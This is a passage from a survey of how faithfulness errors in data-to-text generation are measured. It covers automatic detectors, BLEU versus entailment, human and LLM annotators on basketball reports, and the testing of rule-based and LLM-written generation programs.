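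GPT-5.1 may detect more additions than its score of 18.0 suggests, because an answer counts only if its subject, predicate and object exactly match the expected triple. If GPT-5.1 detects an unsupported statement about the city that an airport serves but writes the predicate as "serves" instead of "city served", it gets no credit. XQDT has learned WebNLG's predicate names from its training data. Exact matching also lowered the scores of versions that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues trained only on WebNLG and tested on E2E. These versions scored above 80 for extra content when similar wording was accepted, but much lower when an exact match was required.

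The gap is smaller when the measures are compared with human judgements. On one set of WebNLG texts, the correlation with people's precision scores was 0.89 for XQDT, 0.81 for GPT-5.1, 0.73 for the entailment method and 0.61 for Data-QuestEval. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have reached 0.81 if it missed most additions. The larger Qwen3-14B version of XQDT reached only 0.60, although it did slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter version on the artificial WebNLG errors, so success on artificial errors is weak evidence of success on real ones.

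On KELM, a corpus of automatically generated texts with naturally occurring errors, XQDT and GPT-5.1 performed almost equally, with F1 scores of 68.9 and 68.1 and confidence intervals about 19 points wide. GPT-5.1 found more of the errors but also raised more false alarms. The comparison may slightly favour XQDT, since the annotators started from its list of errors and then added any it had missed.

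XQDT was weakest on additions in the E2E Challenge texts. Its F1 for deciding whether a text contained any was 23.3, below the entailment method's 31.8. The human labels are a poor standard here because the annotators barely agreed about additions.

Because XQDT identifies each error, its output can also guide corrections. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues took texts by a strong WebNLG generator, gave XQDT's list of errors to another language model to revise them, and repeated this up to three times. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reviser, three rounds raised BLEU from 53.81 to 53.88 and PARENT from 65.60 to 65.71 (both on a scale of 0 to 100). When the same model revised the texts using its own criticism, BLEU fell to 47.26. XQDT's feedback evidently worked better than self-criticism, but such small gains on measures that use reference texts are hardly evidence of better faithfulness.

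The feedback helped much more with the reverse task, extracting triples from text. On the GenWiki dataset, it raised F1 from 40.9 to as much as 50.8. Adding or deleting a triple is a simple edit, whereas correcting a sentence means rewriting it without changing the facts that were already right.

### When BLEU rises and support falls

The Dahlquist sentences show that BLEU can rank a single pair wrongly. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) found that BLEU and support from the source can also move in opposite directions over hundreds of texts by the same model. The study mainly examined LLaDA, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

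Merimi and colleagues had LLaDA describe 500 ToTTo tables, with zero to ten example tables and their human-written descriptions in the prompt. They scored LLaDA's descriptions with BLEU and with an inference model that estimated the probability that each table entailed its description.

| Demonstrations | BLEU | Mean entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 |
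| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 |

With five demonstrations, BLEU nearly doubles and entailment falls by a third. A developer who chose the prompt by BLEU would pick the one with the lowest entailment.

The way Merimi and colleagues prepared the data probably explains much of this. They kept only the highlighted cells of each table, so some references contain names that the model never saw. One input gives the year 2016, the film *Kids in Love* and the role Evelyn, but not the actress, Alma Jodorowsky, who is named in the reference. LLaDA wrote that Maisie Williams played the part. Demonstrations with similar gaps show the model that a description should name an actor, so it has to invent one when the input gives no name. The sentence then resembles the reference except for the name, which raises BLEU, while the invented name lowers entailment. The demonstrations may therefore have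 the same effect as noisy references in training, and might do less harm if the model received the missing names.

Fine-tuning LLaDA on 5,000 examples raised its best BLEU score to 24.2, but entailment in the same setting, with one demonstration, was only 0.36. In a manual check of 30 texts per model, with three demonstrations, 47% of texts were faithful before fine-tuning and 27% after. The sample is so small that this difference could be due to chance.

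The entailment scores also have faults. GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, had a mean score of 0.52 without demonstrations, the same as LLaDA with five. Yet GPT-2 often wrote about something other than the table, and none of its 30 texts in the manual check was faithful. The mean therefore doesn't measure the share of faithful texts, and comparing it across models is risky. The inference model also misclassifies some errors. For another film, LLaDA added an actor's name that wasn't in the input, but the inference model gave a probability above 0.999 that the text contradicted the input.

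Comparing LLaDA with itself on the same tables avoids some but not all of these problems. Merimi and colleagues didn't measure coverage, so part of the high entailment without demonstrations could come from texts that contain fewer facts. They also tested no model larger than eight billion parameters. A larger model might produce fewer invented actors, or it might supply the right one from its training data. The right name would raise BLEU further, but the source still wouldn't support it.

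## How far can human annotators and LLM judges be trusted to find the errors?

Researchers usually validate automatic measures against human judgements, so mistakes in the human labels can make a measure look better or worse than it is. The most thorough test of human annotators in data-to-text generation uses RotoWire basketball reports, which are full of names, totals and comparisons that an annotator has to check.

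### Marking every error in a basketball report

In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three people mark and categorize the errors in each report. The examples below come from a text they assembled from several systems' output.

| Category | Claim in the report | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The Grizzlies led the Suns 59–42 in the first half | The score was 46–52 |
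| Name | The game was on Monday | It was on Wednesday (days count as names) |
| Word | The Grizzlies "out-scored" the Suns in that half | The Suns scored more |
| Context | Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 | Thomas did score 15, but for the Suns |
| Not checkable | Thomas is averaging 19 points so far this season | Statistics sites don't give averages up to a particular date |

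A sixth category, "other", is for nonsense, and annotators rarely needed it.

Finding the errors takes skill. Eighteen people tried the qualifying test on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Ten made no effort, four found fewer than the required 70% of the known errors, and three passed and stayed. Each of the three spent 20 to 30 minutes on a report, and checking one report cost about $30 in total.

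*Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020) describes a test in which annotators checked 21 reports by three neural generators. They found 418 errors, about 20 per report, and the best report had seven. Agreement on the category of each error was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). But Thomson and Reiter calculated this after correcting annotations that broke the guidelines, and agreement varied by category. All three annotators agreed on about 70% of the number and name errors, but on 36% of the word errors. When one annotator disagreed, they had most often marked no error, usually because they had missed a real one.

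Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, extended the work to 90 generated reports and 40 written by people. The generated reports came from Wiseman and colleagues' 2017 system, a 2019 system that plans a report's content before writing it, and a 2020 system that groups statistics by player and team. The table shows the average number of errors per report.

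| Writer | Number | Name | Word | Context | Not checkable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 generator | 10.33 | 6.50 | 6.30 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 24.33 |
| 2019 generator | 7.50 | 5.67 | 4.37 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 18.80 |
| 2020 generator | 4.67 | 5.53 | 4.63 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 16.83 |
| Human | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 3.25 | 4.83 |

Most of the errors that annotators marked in the human-written reports are statements they couldn't check, probably because the writers knew things about the teams that aren't in statistics tables. Without these, the human reports average 1.58 errors. In one report, the writer gave a player 43 minutes on court instead of 34 and called a teammate's 28 points a "game-high", though an opponent had scored 36. Thomson and Reiter suggested in 2020 that a publishable report should have fewer than one error, a standard that the professional writers didn't meet either.

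The relation generation measure had given the two later generators a precision of over 87%, which makes them look much more accurate than these counts do. When Thomson and Reiter tested an extended version of that measure against their annotations, it found 34% of the number errors, 39% of the name errors and no errors of any other type.

Thomson and colleagues estimate that each annotator working alone found 82 to 87% of the errors, and that any two together found at least 95%. These figures are probably too high, because the same three annotators produced the list of errors, which leaves out any that all three missed. A better check is the 355 errors that the researchers planted in the human-written reports to keep the annotators alert. At least two annotators found 94% of these, but the planted errors were simple, such as a swapped name or an altered number.

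A single annotator, even when screened and well paid, therefore misses perhaps one error in six. This is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from the small differences in Huidrom and colleagues' single-annotator counts.

### Programs that try to find the same errors

This protocol costs $30 a report, which few developers can afford, so Thomson and Reiter organised a competition to find a cheaper method. They released 60 annotated reports for training and kept back 30 more, with 622 listed mistakes, for testing. In *Generation Challenges*, Thomson and Reiter (2021) compare the entries by recall (the share of the listed mistakes that an entry found) and precision (the share of the mistakes an entry reported that were on the list).

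The best automatic entry, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, used a rule-based generator to write true sentences from the game data. For each sentence in the report, the program selected the most similar of these true sentences, and a language model used them to mark the wrong words. In the best entry overall, from Laval University, a program highlighted suspicious words and one person made the final annotations.

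| Category | Best automatic entry: recall | Precision | Person helped by a program: recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Number | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Context | 0 | – | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Not checkable | 0 | – | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| All | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The person helped by a program found about as many errors as one of the original annotators working alone, and in much less time. The automatic entry looked at each sentence separately, so it couldn't have found context errors. For example, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" is misleading only after a sentence about the Grizzlies.

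All the automatic entries missed the same 84 mistakes. Only 27 of these were simple, such as giving one player's statistics to another. In 26, the report compared two teams wrongly, as when it described the Nets as "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". Another 14 involved the phrase "the only other", as in the only other Net to reach double figures. To check this, a program has to find every Net with ten or more points and make sure the report has already mentioned the others. Thomson and Reiter expect such mistakes to make up a larger share of the total as generators get better at copying numbers.

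### What counts as an error

Careful annotators can still disagree, because some mistakes can be marked in more than one way. One report gives Lou Williams 30 points and six rebounds, which are Solomon Hill's figures. An annotator could mark one wrong name or two wrong numbers. Under the guidelines, annotators should choose whichever needs fewer corrections, but this is not always easy to work out. One garbled sentence about a "Dwyane Dragic" has seven errors if it is about Goran Dragic and nine if it is about Williams.

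Whether statements are checked against the real world or against the data matters more. Thomson and Reiter count a statement as an error if it is false in the real world, even if the system had no data about it. They don't mark an error when a system correctly guesses a team's next opponent. They also want to allow reasonable inferences, for example that a Memphis home game took place in Memphis, which is nearly always true. Their counts therefore measure accuracy rather than faithfulness to the data. The two mostly coincide for the neural generators, because guesses about missing data were usually wrong. They differ for the human writers, whose reports contain few false statements even though an estimated 40% of the content of such reports can't be traced to the data.

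*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) instead defines errors in terms of logical consequence. Let I be the input and O the output text, and write I ⊨ O if O must be true whenever I is. If the input describes a cheap Italian restaurant, there are five possible cases.

| Relation | Name | Example output |
|---|---|---|
| I ⊨ O and O ⊨ I | Well matched | An affordable Italian restaurant |
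| I ⊨ O only | Too weak | An Italian restaurant |
| O ⊨ I only | Too strong | An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant |
| Neither, but both can be true | Independent | A vegetarian restaurant |
| Neither, and I ⊨ not-O | Contradictory | An affordable Norwegian restaurant |

Older schemes merge some of these cases. Dušek and Kasner's entailment method gives the last two the same label, an omission plus a hallucination. The intrinsic–extrinsic distinction classes both vegetarian examples as extrinsic hallucinations, although one also omits the price and the cuisine.

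The definition is exact, but applying it still requires deciding what the words mean. Suppose the source gives a temperature of 14.31°C and the text gives 14°C. If "14" means exactly 14, the text contradicts the source. If it means anything from 13.5 to 14.5, as most readers would assume, the text is consistent with the source but too weak. The size of a numerical error also doesn't always show how much it matters. Thomson and colleagues point out that for a player with nine rebounds, writing ten may be worse than writing eight, because ten can turn an ordinary performance into a "double-double".

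Vague words cause similar trouble. Van Deemter asks whether "a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22°C. The basketball annotators disagreed about "frontcourt", which some people take to mean two players and others three. A literal reader could also mark "wall-to-wall sunshine" as an addition because the weather data contain nothing about walls.

Other statements are true but lead the reader to a false conclusion. Van Deemter gives the example of someone who boasts of a permanent job without saying the company is almost bankrupt. A forecast that leaves out a hurricane misleads in the same way, since readers will assume there isn't one. An omission can do as much harm as an invented fact, and an annotator can recognise a misleading omission only by thinking about what readers will infer.

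Calò's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, reports the first test of this logical framework on real data-to-text tasks, with both people and language models as annotators. The human annotators reached only low to modest accuracy, depending on the domain, while the models showed some promise. One likely reason for the low accuracy is that an annotator has to answer at least two questions correctly to choose the right case. Someone who gets each of two questions right 80% of the time, independently, will choose correctly only 64% of the time. The framework also applies in full only when a text is supposed to express the whole source. It would label every sensible basketball report too weak, because such reports leave out some of the data.

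### Language models as annotators

An LLM judge can do the same job as the basketball annotators if it is prompted to mark the exact words that are wrong and give each error a category. This is called span annotation, and it is more useful to developers than a score from 1 to 5 because they can check each mark.

People also find it hard to mark the exact span of an error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared several models with human annotators on errors in translations. The F1 score between two rounds of human annotation was at most 0.51, and the models usually agreed with the humans less than the humans agreed with each other. Among the common categories, however, GPT-OSS-120B matched the human level on mistranslations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched it on grammar. Every model scored zero on the rare category of untranslated text, but the two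 human rounds reached only 0.12, so the human labels are a poor standard for judging models in that category.

LLM judges also mark errors that aren't there. For *LEMON* (2026), researchers had Qwen2.5 32B mark hallucinations in summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured records, then checked 90 of the texts, with 220 marked spans, by hand. Most of the judge's mistakes were false alarms, particularly in the answers and the data-to-text descriptions, and clear misses were rare. The audit is small, but it fits with GPT-5.1 raising more false alarms than XQDT on the KELM texts. Judges can also differ widely in how readily they mark errors. In the descriptions of general facts by Song and colleagues' fine-tuned model, one judge marked four times as many errors as the other.

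In *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, Onderková and Dušek describe both trained measures and LLM judges as having limited reliability, especially for statements that make an inference rather than copy a value.

Some of these statements are easier to check with code. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, had four open models write statements such as "Most people over 70 are self-employed or retired" about 100 artificial tables. The models then wrote a short Python program to test each statement, seeing the column names but not the values. If R is the set of people over 70 and S the set who are self-employed or retired, the program has to test whether

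|R ∩ S| > ½|R|

The answer comes from counting rows, so the model doesn't have to read and compare the values itself. For the best model, GPT-OSS-120B, the programs' verdicts agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. The method also shows that mentioning only things in the table is weak evidence that a text is true. All of Llama 3.1 8B's statements met that standard, but only 48.7% of them were true.

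The tables had only 15 rows, and the formula defines "most" in advance. Code can't determine what "strong" means in "a strong first half", and a program that tests the wrong condition will return a wrong answer with no sign of uncertainty.

### The right ranking with the wrong errors

In the 2024 test on QUINTD-1, human annotators and GPT-4 each found errors in more than 80% of the texts. Two checkers can agree on a total like this while marking different words. It is therefore much easier for them to agree on which system is better (system-level agreement) than to find the same mistakes (error-level agreement).

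The basketball figures illustrate how this happens. Suppose that a judge has the recall and precision of the best automatic entry in each category, and that these rates are the same for all three generators. Applying these rates to the average errors per report gives the following results.

| Generator | Real errors | Found | Missed | False alarms | Total marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 24.3 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 23.2 |
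| 2019 | 18.8 | 12.3 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 17.4 |
| 2020 | 16.8 | 10.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 14.7 |

The judge ranks the generators correctly, and its error totals are close to the real ones because its false alarms roughly offset the errors it misses. But about 30% of its marks are wrong, and it misses six to eight errors in every report, which an editor who corrected only the marked words would leave in. The judge also finds no context errors, so a developer who switched from the 2017 generator to the 2020 one wouldn't learn that the new one makes almost seven times as many of them.

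The ranking becomes less reliable as systems improve. If the judge still raised five false alarms per report, a generator that made one real error per report would get about 5.7 marks, and one that made two would get about 6.3. The second generator would make twice as many errors but get only 12% more marks, a difference that chance could easily hide.

The calculation also assumes the judge is equally error-prone on every system. If it raised more false alarms for one system's style of writing, or for one version of an experiment, it could reverse the ranking, and collecting more texts wouldn't correct this.

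### How well researchers document human evaluation

If LLM judges are measured against human labels, readers need to know how researchers obtained those labels. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers on generating longer texts, all published at the main computational linguistics conferences from 2023 to 2025. They checked each paper for 20 details needed to repeat or interpret its human evaluation.

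Only about half of the papers included the guidelines given to annotators, or explained why they had chosen to evaluate one quality rather than another. Very few calculated in advance how many texts they needed, or reported how certain their results were. These counts are generous, because Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however thin. Their own labels were also imperfect, since the contributing annotators agreed with the lead authors 81% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51.

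Human evaluation is also becoming less common in this field. Based on Mei and colleagues' paper counts, 61% of papers on longer texts used it in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. They used language models to sort the papers, so the percentages are approximate, but the drop in 2025 is large. The use of LLM judges appears to be growing.

Studies of hallucination have the same gaps. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) surveys human evaluations of hallucinations in generated text. Calò's thesis, which includes a survey on the subject, notes that papers often don't report the annotation guidelines, how well the annotators agreed, who they were, or how much they were paid. Without the guidelines, a reader can't tell whether a rounded number or a reasonable inference counted as an error.

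### Making a judge's counts usable

A developer who relies on a judge needs some human labels that played no part in choosing the judge or its prompt, as with the 30 reports that Thomson and Reiter kept back. These labels make it possible to correct the judge's counts:

estimated errors = marked errors × precision ÷ recall

If a judge marks 100 number errors with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.78, the texts contain an estimated 96 number errors (100 × 0.75 / 0.78). The labels used to measure precision and recall should include texts from every system under comparison, since a judge may be more accurate on some systems than on others.

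The correction has to be made separately for each category of error. Recall was 0.69 for all errors together but zero for context errors. When recall is zero, the correction cannot estimate how many errors there are, so people have to look for context errors themselves. Measuring recall precisely for a rare category also takes many labelled texts. The first 21 basketball reports contained only 19 context errors, and if a judge found about half of them, the standard error of its recall would be 11 percentage points.

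Using several judges helps if they miss different errors. The best automatic entry in the 2021 competition missed 31% of the mistakes, but all the automatic entries together missed only 14%. Accepting every judge's marks also lets in all their false alarms, so this suits a first pass that a person will review. Keeping only the marks that judges share reduces false alarms but misses more errors. When two of the basketball annotators marked the same error, it was real about 99% of the time, but any pair agreed on only 68 to 74% of the errors.

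## What can be verified when text comes from rules, including rules that a language model wrote?

Human annotators and LLM judges look for errors in finished texts, and both miss some. With a rule-based system, people can also read and test the program before it writes anything for the public. Reiter (2025), in *Natural Language Generation*, calls these systems "testable and auditable" and says that, software bugs aside, they never produce anything crazy or inappropriate. The usefulness of these checks depends on which errors they can find.

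### Checking a template program

The Associated Press's *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026) ends with a note saying that the company Automated Insights generated it from financial data. The pseudocode below does a small part of the same job. The words in braces are the template's slots.

```
required fields: company, date, profit, forecast, old_price, new_price

if any required field is empty:
    stop and alert an editor

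write "{company} reported a profit of {profit} cents per share on {date}."

if profit > forecast: write "This beat the forecast of {forecast} cents."
if profit = forecast: write "This matched the forecast."
if profit < forecast: write "This missed the forecast of {forecast} cents."

change = 100 × (new_price − old_price) / old_price

if change > 0: write "Its shares have risen {round(change)}% this year."
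if change = 0: write "Its share price has not changed this year."
if change < 0: write "Its shares have fallen {round(−change)}% this year."
```

Netflix earned 80 cents per share against a forecast of 79, so the program would write that the profit beat the forecast. A developer can trace each part of the text to where it came from.

| Words in the text | Origin |
|---|---|
| "80 cents" | The field *profit* |
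| "beat" | A comparison of *profit* and *forecast* |
| The percentage | A calculation from *old_price* and *new_price* |
| "this year" | Fixed words in the template |

The fixed words need the closest reading. "This year" is correct only if *old_price* is the price at the start of the year, and the program does not check this. The error in the RotoWire template was also in the fixed words, which gave every game the same made-up fixtures.

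The developer can also confirm that the text uses every required field and that the program stops if one is empty. A check for empty fields would have stopped a football report that the *Columbus Dispatch* published in August 2023 with labels such as "winning team mascot" in place of the mascots. According to KSL's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles*, an AI service called LedeAI produced the text.

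The program makes two choices with three branches each, so three well-chosen tests can run every branch and nine can run every combination. With ten such choices, three tests could still run every branch, but there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Some errors appear only in certain combinations, such as an "it" that refers to the wrong thing after one particular sentence.

Running a branch once doesn't prove that it works for every value. If the shares have risen by 0.3%, this program writes that they have "risen 0%", and if the company made a loss, it reports "a profit of −12 cents". Reiter (2018), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in NLG*, gives a similar example: "Sales increased in N countries" needs different wording when N is 0 or 1. Unusual cases like these take up most of the code in a robust system. Each component also has to be more reliable than the whole system. If a system has ten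 components that each work 99% of the time and fail independently, the whole system works only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). For the whole system to work 99% of the time, each component has to work 99.9% of the time.

A program without random variation always gives the same text for the same source, so a test result remains valid until someone changes the code. Some systems vary their wording on purpose, which makes testing harder. Arria's *Testing NLG Studio projects*, the documentation for a commercial text generator, warns that tests must allow for several correct outputs from the same data.

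Careful testing still leaves bugs. *How do I Build an NLG System* (Reiter, 2017) describes BT-Nurse, a system that wrote handover reports for nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The developers debugged it for a few months, mostly on a fixed set of test data, but when nurses tried it on the ward, many of their complaints were about remaining bugs. Hospital practice had also changed since the developers collected the test data. Reiter recommends that other developers read the code, that dedicated testers test each module and the whole system, and that subject experts read the texts.

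### Errors that pass the checks

These checks compare the text with the source, so they can't detect errors in the source itself. In June 2017, software at the US Geological Survey mistook new research on a 1925 earthquake for a current event and sent an alert. CBS News reported that the *Los Angeles Times* published an automated story about the earthquake and quickly had to retract it. The alert was dated 29 June 2025, eight years in the future, as the BBC noted in *California earthquake alarm sounded*. A rule that rejected future dates would have caught the error, but only because the alert happened to contain an impossible date.

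Missing data can be harder to notice. Reiter (2019), in *Bad Data Means Bad Output*, describes students who had to write a program that produced short biographies of actors, including how many Academy Awards each had won. The data listed none for Sean Connery, who had won one. A program that counts the entries could write that Connery never won an Academy Award. An empty list of awards is normal for most actors, so a check for empty fields wouldn't help. Reiter told the students to be faithful to the data, but notes that real users don't care whose fault an inaccurate text is.

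Developers can sometimes repair the data. Nurses and doctors often entered treatments into the hospital record late and gave the wrong time. The BT-Nurse developers estimated the real time from sensor readings such as heart rate, which change when a baby receives treatment. This took a lot of work but substantially improved many of the reports. No comparable evidence was available for Connery's award.

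A comparison can mislead even when both of its values are correct. In July 2015, the Associated Press published an automated story that said Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year. In fact, as Business Insider's *Humans* explained, the price had doubled, and Netflix had then split each share into seven. If the price in January was P, each new share was worth 2P/7, and

2/7 − 1 = −0.71

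The result is exactly the fall that the story reported, though anyone who had held the shares since January had doubled their money. Fusion's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* reported that the agency hadn't yet found the cause, but the arithmetic strongly suggests that the story compared a price from before the split with one from after it. The pseudocode above would make the same mistake, even though its values would trace to the right fields and its branch for falling prices would work as intended.

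The Netflix report from July 2026 has a milder problem. It says revenue of $12.56 billion "did not meet" forecasts of $12.57 billion. The wording is faithful to the data, but a reader might take a difference of only about 0.1% for bad news. A developer could add a branch for results close to the forecast, but would have to decide what counts as close.

Descriptive words require similar decisions. *Accuracy Errors Go Beyond Getting Facts Wrong* (Reiter, 2020) discusses a basketball report that called a team's 36% success rate on long-range shots "meager", although the league average was 35% and the other team managed 25%. A neural generator wrote the report, but a rule that used "meager" for anything below 40% would produce the same word. For SumTime, a rule-based system that writes weather forecasts, Reiter and colleagues studied how human forecasters used words and how readers understood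 them, then chose the least ambiguous ones. Some readers preferred SumTime's forecasts to those written by people.

An unforeseen date format can cause errors that only sometimes show. Suppose a program reads the month first, but a new data supplier puts the day first. The program will read 04/07/2026, meant as 4 July, as 7 April. For 221 dates in the year, the day is above 12, so the month will be invalid and the program will probably stop. It will read 12 dates correctly, such as 5 May, and get the other 132 wrong without warning. If the developer tests it only with dates from early in the month, it will seem to work.

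Programs also need a way to handle facts that no rule covers. One option is a default rule that prints the subject, predicate and object in order. This gives a good sentence for (Abilene, is part of, Texas). But (Anna, parent, Maria), which means that Anna's parent is Maria, becomes "Anna parent Maria". A reader could easily take this to mean that Anna is the parent, even though every value traces to the source and nothing is missing. Stopping to ask for a new rule would be safer, but then the reader gets no text.

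### A language model that writes one rule per example

This default rule comes from a system described in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems* (Warczyński, Lango and Dušek, 2025). The system's other rules are short pieces of Python code that the language model Llama 3 70B wrote in advance. The finished system generates text without using the model.

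Warczyński and colleagues built the system by going through the WebNLG training examples one by one. If no existing rule covered an example's combination of predicates, they gave Llama 3 the triples and the human reference text and asked for code that would produce the text from the triples and also work for other names and values. They ran the code and accepted the rule if its output was within five single-character edits of the reference. If not, the model could try to correct the code twice and then start over once. This produced 3,408 rules.

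To cover combinations of predicates that were not in the training data, they grouped predicates that tend to occur together. For each pair, triple and quadruple in a group, Llama 3 made up an example and a reference text, then wrote a rule for it. This added about 110,000 rules but barely changed the test set scores.

The finished system first looks for a rule with exactly the same predicates as the source. If there isn't one, it applies the rule that covers the most triples, then repeats this with the remaining triples. It uses the default rule only for triples that no other rule covers.

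The test for accepting a rule compares its output with the reference text, not with the triples, so the rules can inherit errors from the references. One published rule for people with a birth date, a birthplace, a university and an award ends with "He won the prestigious {award}". The triples don't include the person's gender or whether the award is prestigious. The reference text almost certainly contained the word "prestigious", because a rule that added it would have been 12 edits away from the reference and failed the test. A more faithful rule that left the word out would have failed for the same reason. The finished system will call any award prestigious when the triples have these four predicates.

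Other rules fit their single example too closely. A rule for a company's industry and product apparently came from an example about web applications. It would describe a tyre maker as offering "applications in the automotive industry" and producing "tyres services". The model was instructed to write general code, but the acceptance test used only the values from the original example, so it couldn't detect this fault.

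In *TempLM*, an older system by Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2022), a fine-tuned language model wrote descriptions, and the names and values in them were replaced with slots to make templates. The system kept the templates to which the model assigned the highest probability across many similar sources, which removed those that suited only one restaurant. When the source contained unfamiliar names such as Starbucks, 83% of the texts from the fine-tuned network BART were unfaithful, compared with none of TempLM's. People can read all of TempLM's templates in advance, but it still needs a language model to choose among them when it generates text. A word like "prestigious" could also pass the probability test if the model gave it a high probability in most biographies.

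### A language model that writes a whole program

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, took a different approach that needs no reference texts from people. They used five agents, which are language models with separate instructions and tasks:

- The test engineer makes up sets of triples until at least three of them contain each predicate.
- The software architect lists the functions that the program needs.
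- The software engineer writes the functions one at a time.
- The evaluator runs the program on the test triples and asks a language model whether each text is correct.
- The code analyst studies the failures and decides whether to rewrite some functions or redesign the whole program.

The process stops when the program passes all the tests or after 10 or 25 rounds, depending on the model. For each WebNLG topic, Lango and Dušek ran the process three times and kept the program that passed the most tests. This gave 16 programs with an average of 168 lines of code. A typical program groups the triples by subject, turns each group into a clause and joins the clauses into sentences. Like the rules that Llama 3 wrote, these programs generate text without a language model.

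In both studies, experts in language technology checked a random sample of WebNLG texts. Minor hallucinations are slips such as a misspelt name, and major ones are claims that the data don't support.

| System | Texts checked | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Disfluencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from examples (Llama 3) | 75 | 4% | 13% | 8% | 13% |
| Prompted Llama 3 | 75 | 8% | 7% | 7% | 19% |
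| Fine-tuned BART | 75 | 20% | 33% | 19% | 16% |
| Agents' programs (GPT-4.1) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 6% | 19% |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 | 100 | 7% | 5% | 6% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned BART | 100 | 22% | 40% | 25% | 20% |

The rules from examples produced far fewer major hallucinations than BART, but about twice as many as prompted Llama 3, which wrote the rules. The difference from Llama 3 was only about ten against five in 75 texts, so it could be due to chance. Warczyński and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated, because Llama 3 could invent facts in the reference texts it wrote and then make mistakes in the rules. They also note that Llama 3 may have seen the WebNLG test data during training, which would inflate the prompted model's results.

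The agents' programs avoid most of these problems because their tests compare the text with the source. The evaluator has to reject any text with additional or incorrect information, so "prestigious" should fail, and there is no reference text that could raise the score for using it. Each function also has to work for many sets of triples, so wording that suits only one set is more likely to fail a test.

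The model that writes the programs also matters. GPT-4.1 is stronger than Llama 3, and the two studies used different samples of texts, so the gap between 13% and zero doesn't measure the effect of the method alone. When Llama 3.3 wrote the agents' programs, an LLM judge marked additions in 4.9% of the texts, against 2.9% when GPT-4.1 wrote them. In another experiment, Lango and Dušek replaced the made-up tests with WebNLG training examples, and the scores fell slightly. But those scores measure similarity to reference texts, so they don't show whether the programs' output also contained more additions.

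Both comparisons use old baselines. In October 2026, *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* tested GPT-5 and other newer models on WebNLG. These models may invent less than Llama 3.3 when prompted, and newer models may also write better programs. The approach has also spread beyond text generation. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) repeatedly asked a coding model for the next rule in a set that sorts examples into classes. The resulting rules were competitive with those from the best existing rule-learning methods on tables, and much better on text.

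### What zero errors in 100 texts means

Finding no hallucinations in 100 texts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If a share *p* of all texts contain a hallucination, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a clean sample at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For 100 texts, the limit is 2.95%. To get it down to 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 texts and find nothing.

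The LLM judge marked additions in 2.9% of the GPT-4.1 programs' texts on the whole WebNLG test set. If this is the true rate, a sample of 100 texts would contain none about 5% of the time. So the human and automatic results are only just compatible, and some of the judge's marks are probably false alarms. The judge doesn't seem to be far off overall, since it marked additions in 4.4% of prompted Llama 3.3's texts and the human experts found major hallucinations in 5%.

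But the judge isn't independent of the systems it compares. Llama 3.3 served as the evaluator during the programs' development, as the final judge and as the prompted baseline. If it misses some kind of error, its feedback would not have led the agents to remove that error from the programs, and the final evaluation would miss it too. It may also rate its own texts too highly. The human check doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence even though it is small.

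A random sample is also an inefficient way to test a program. Suppose a faulty branch runs for one source in 200. A sample of 100 sources will miss it 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰), while running the common branches over and over. A developer who can read the code can choose a source that runs the rare branch. A neural generator has no branches to list, so people have to rely much more on sampling.

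### Unfamiliar names and formats

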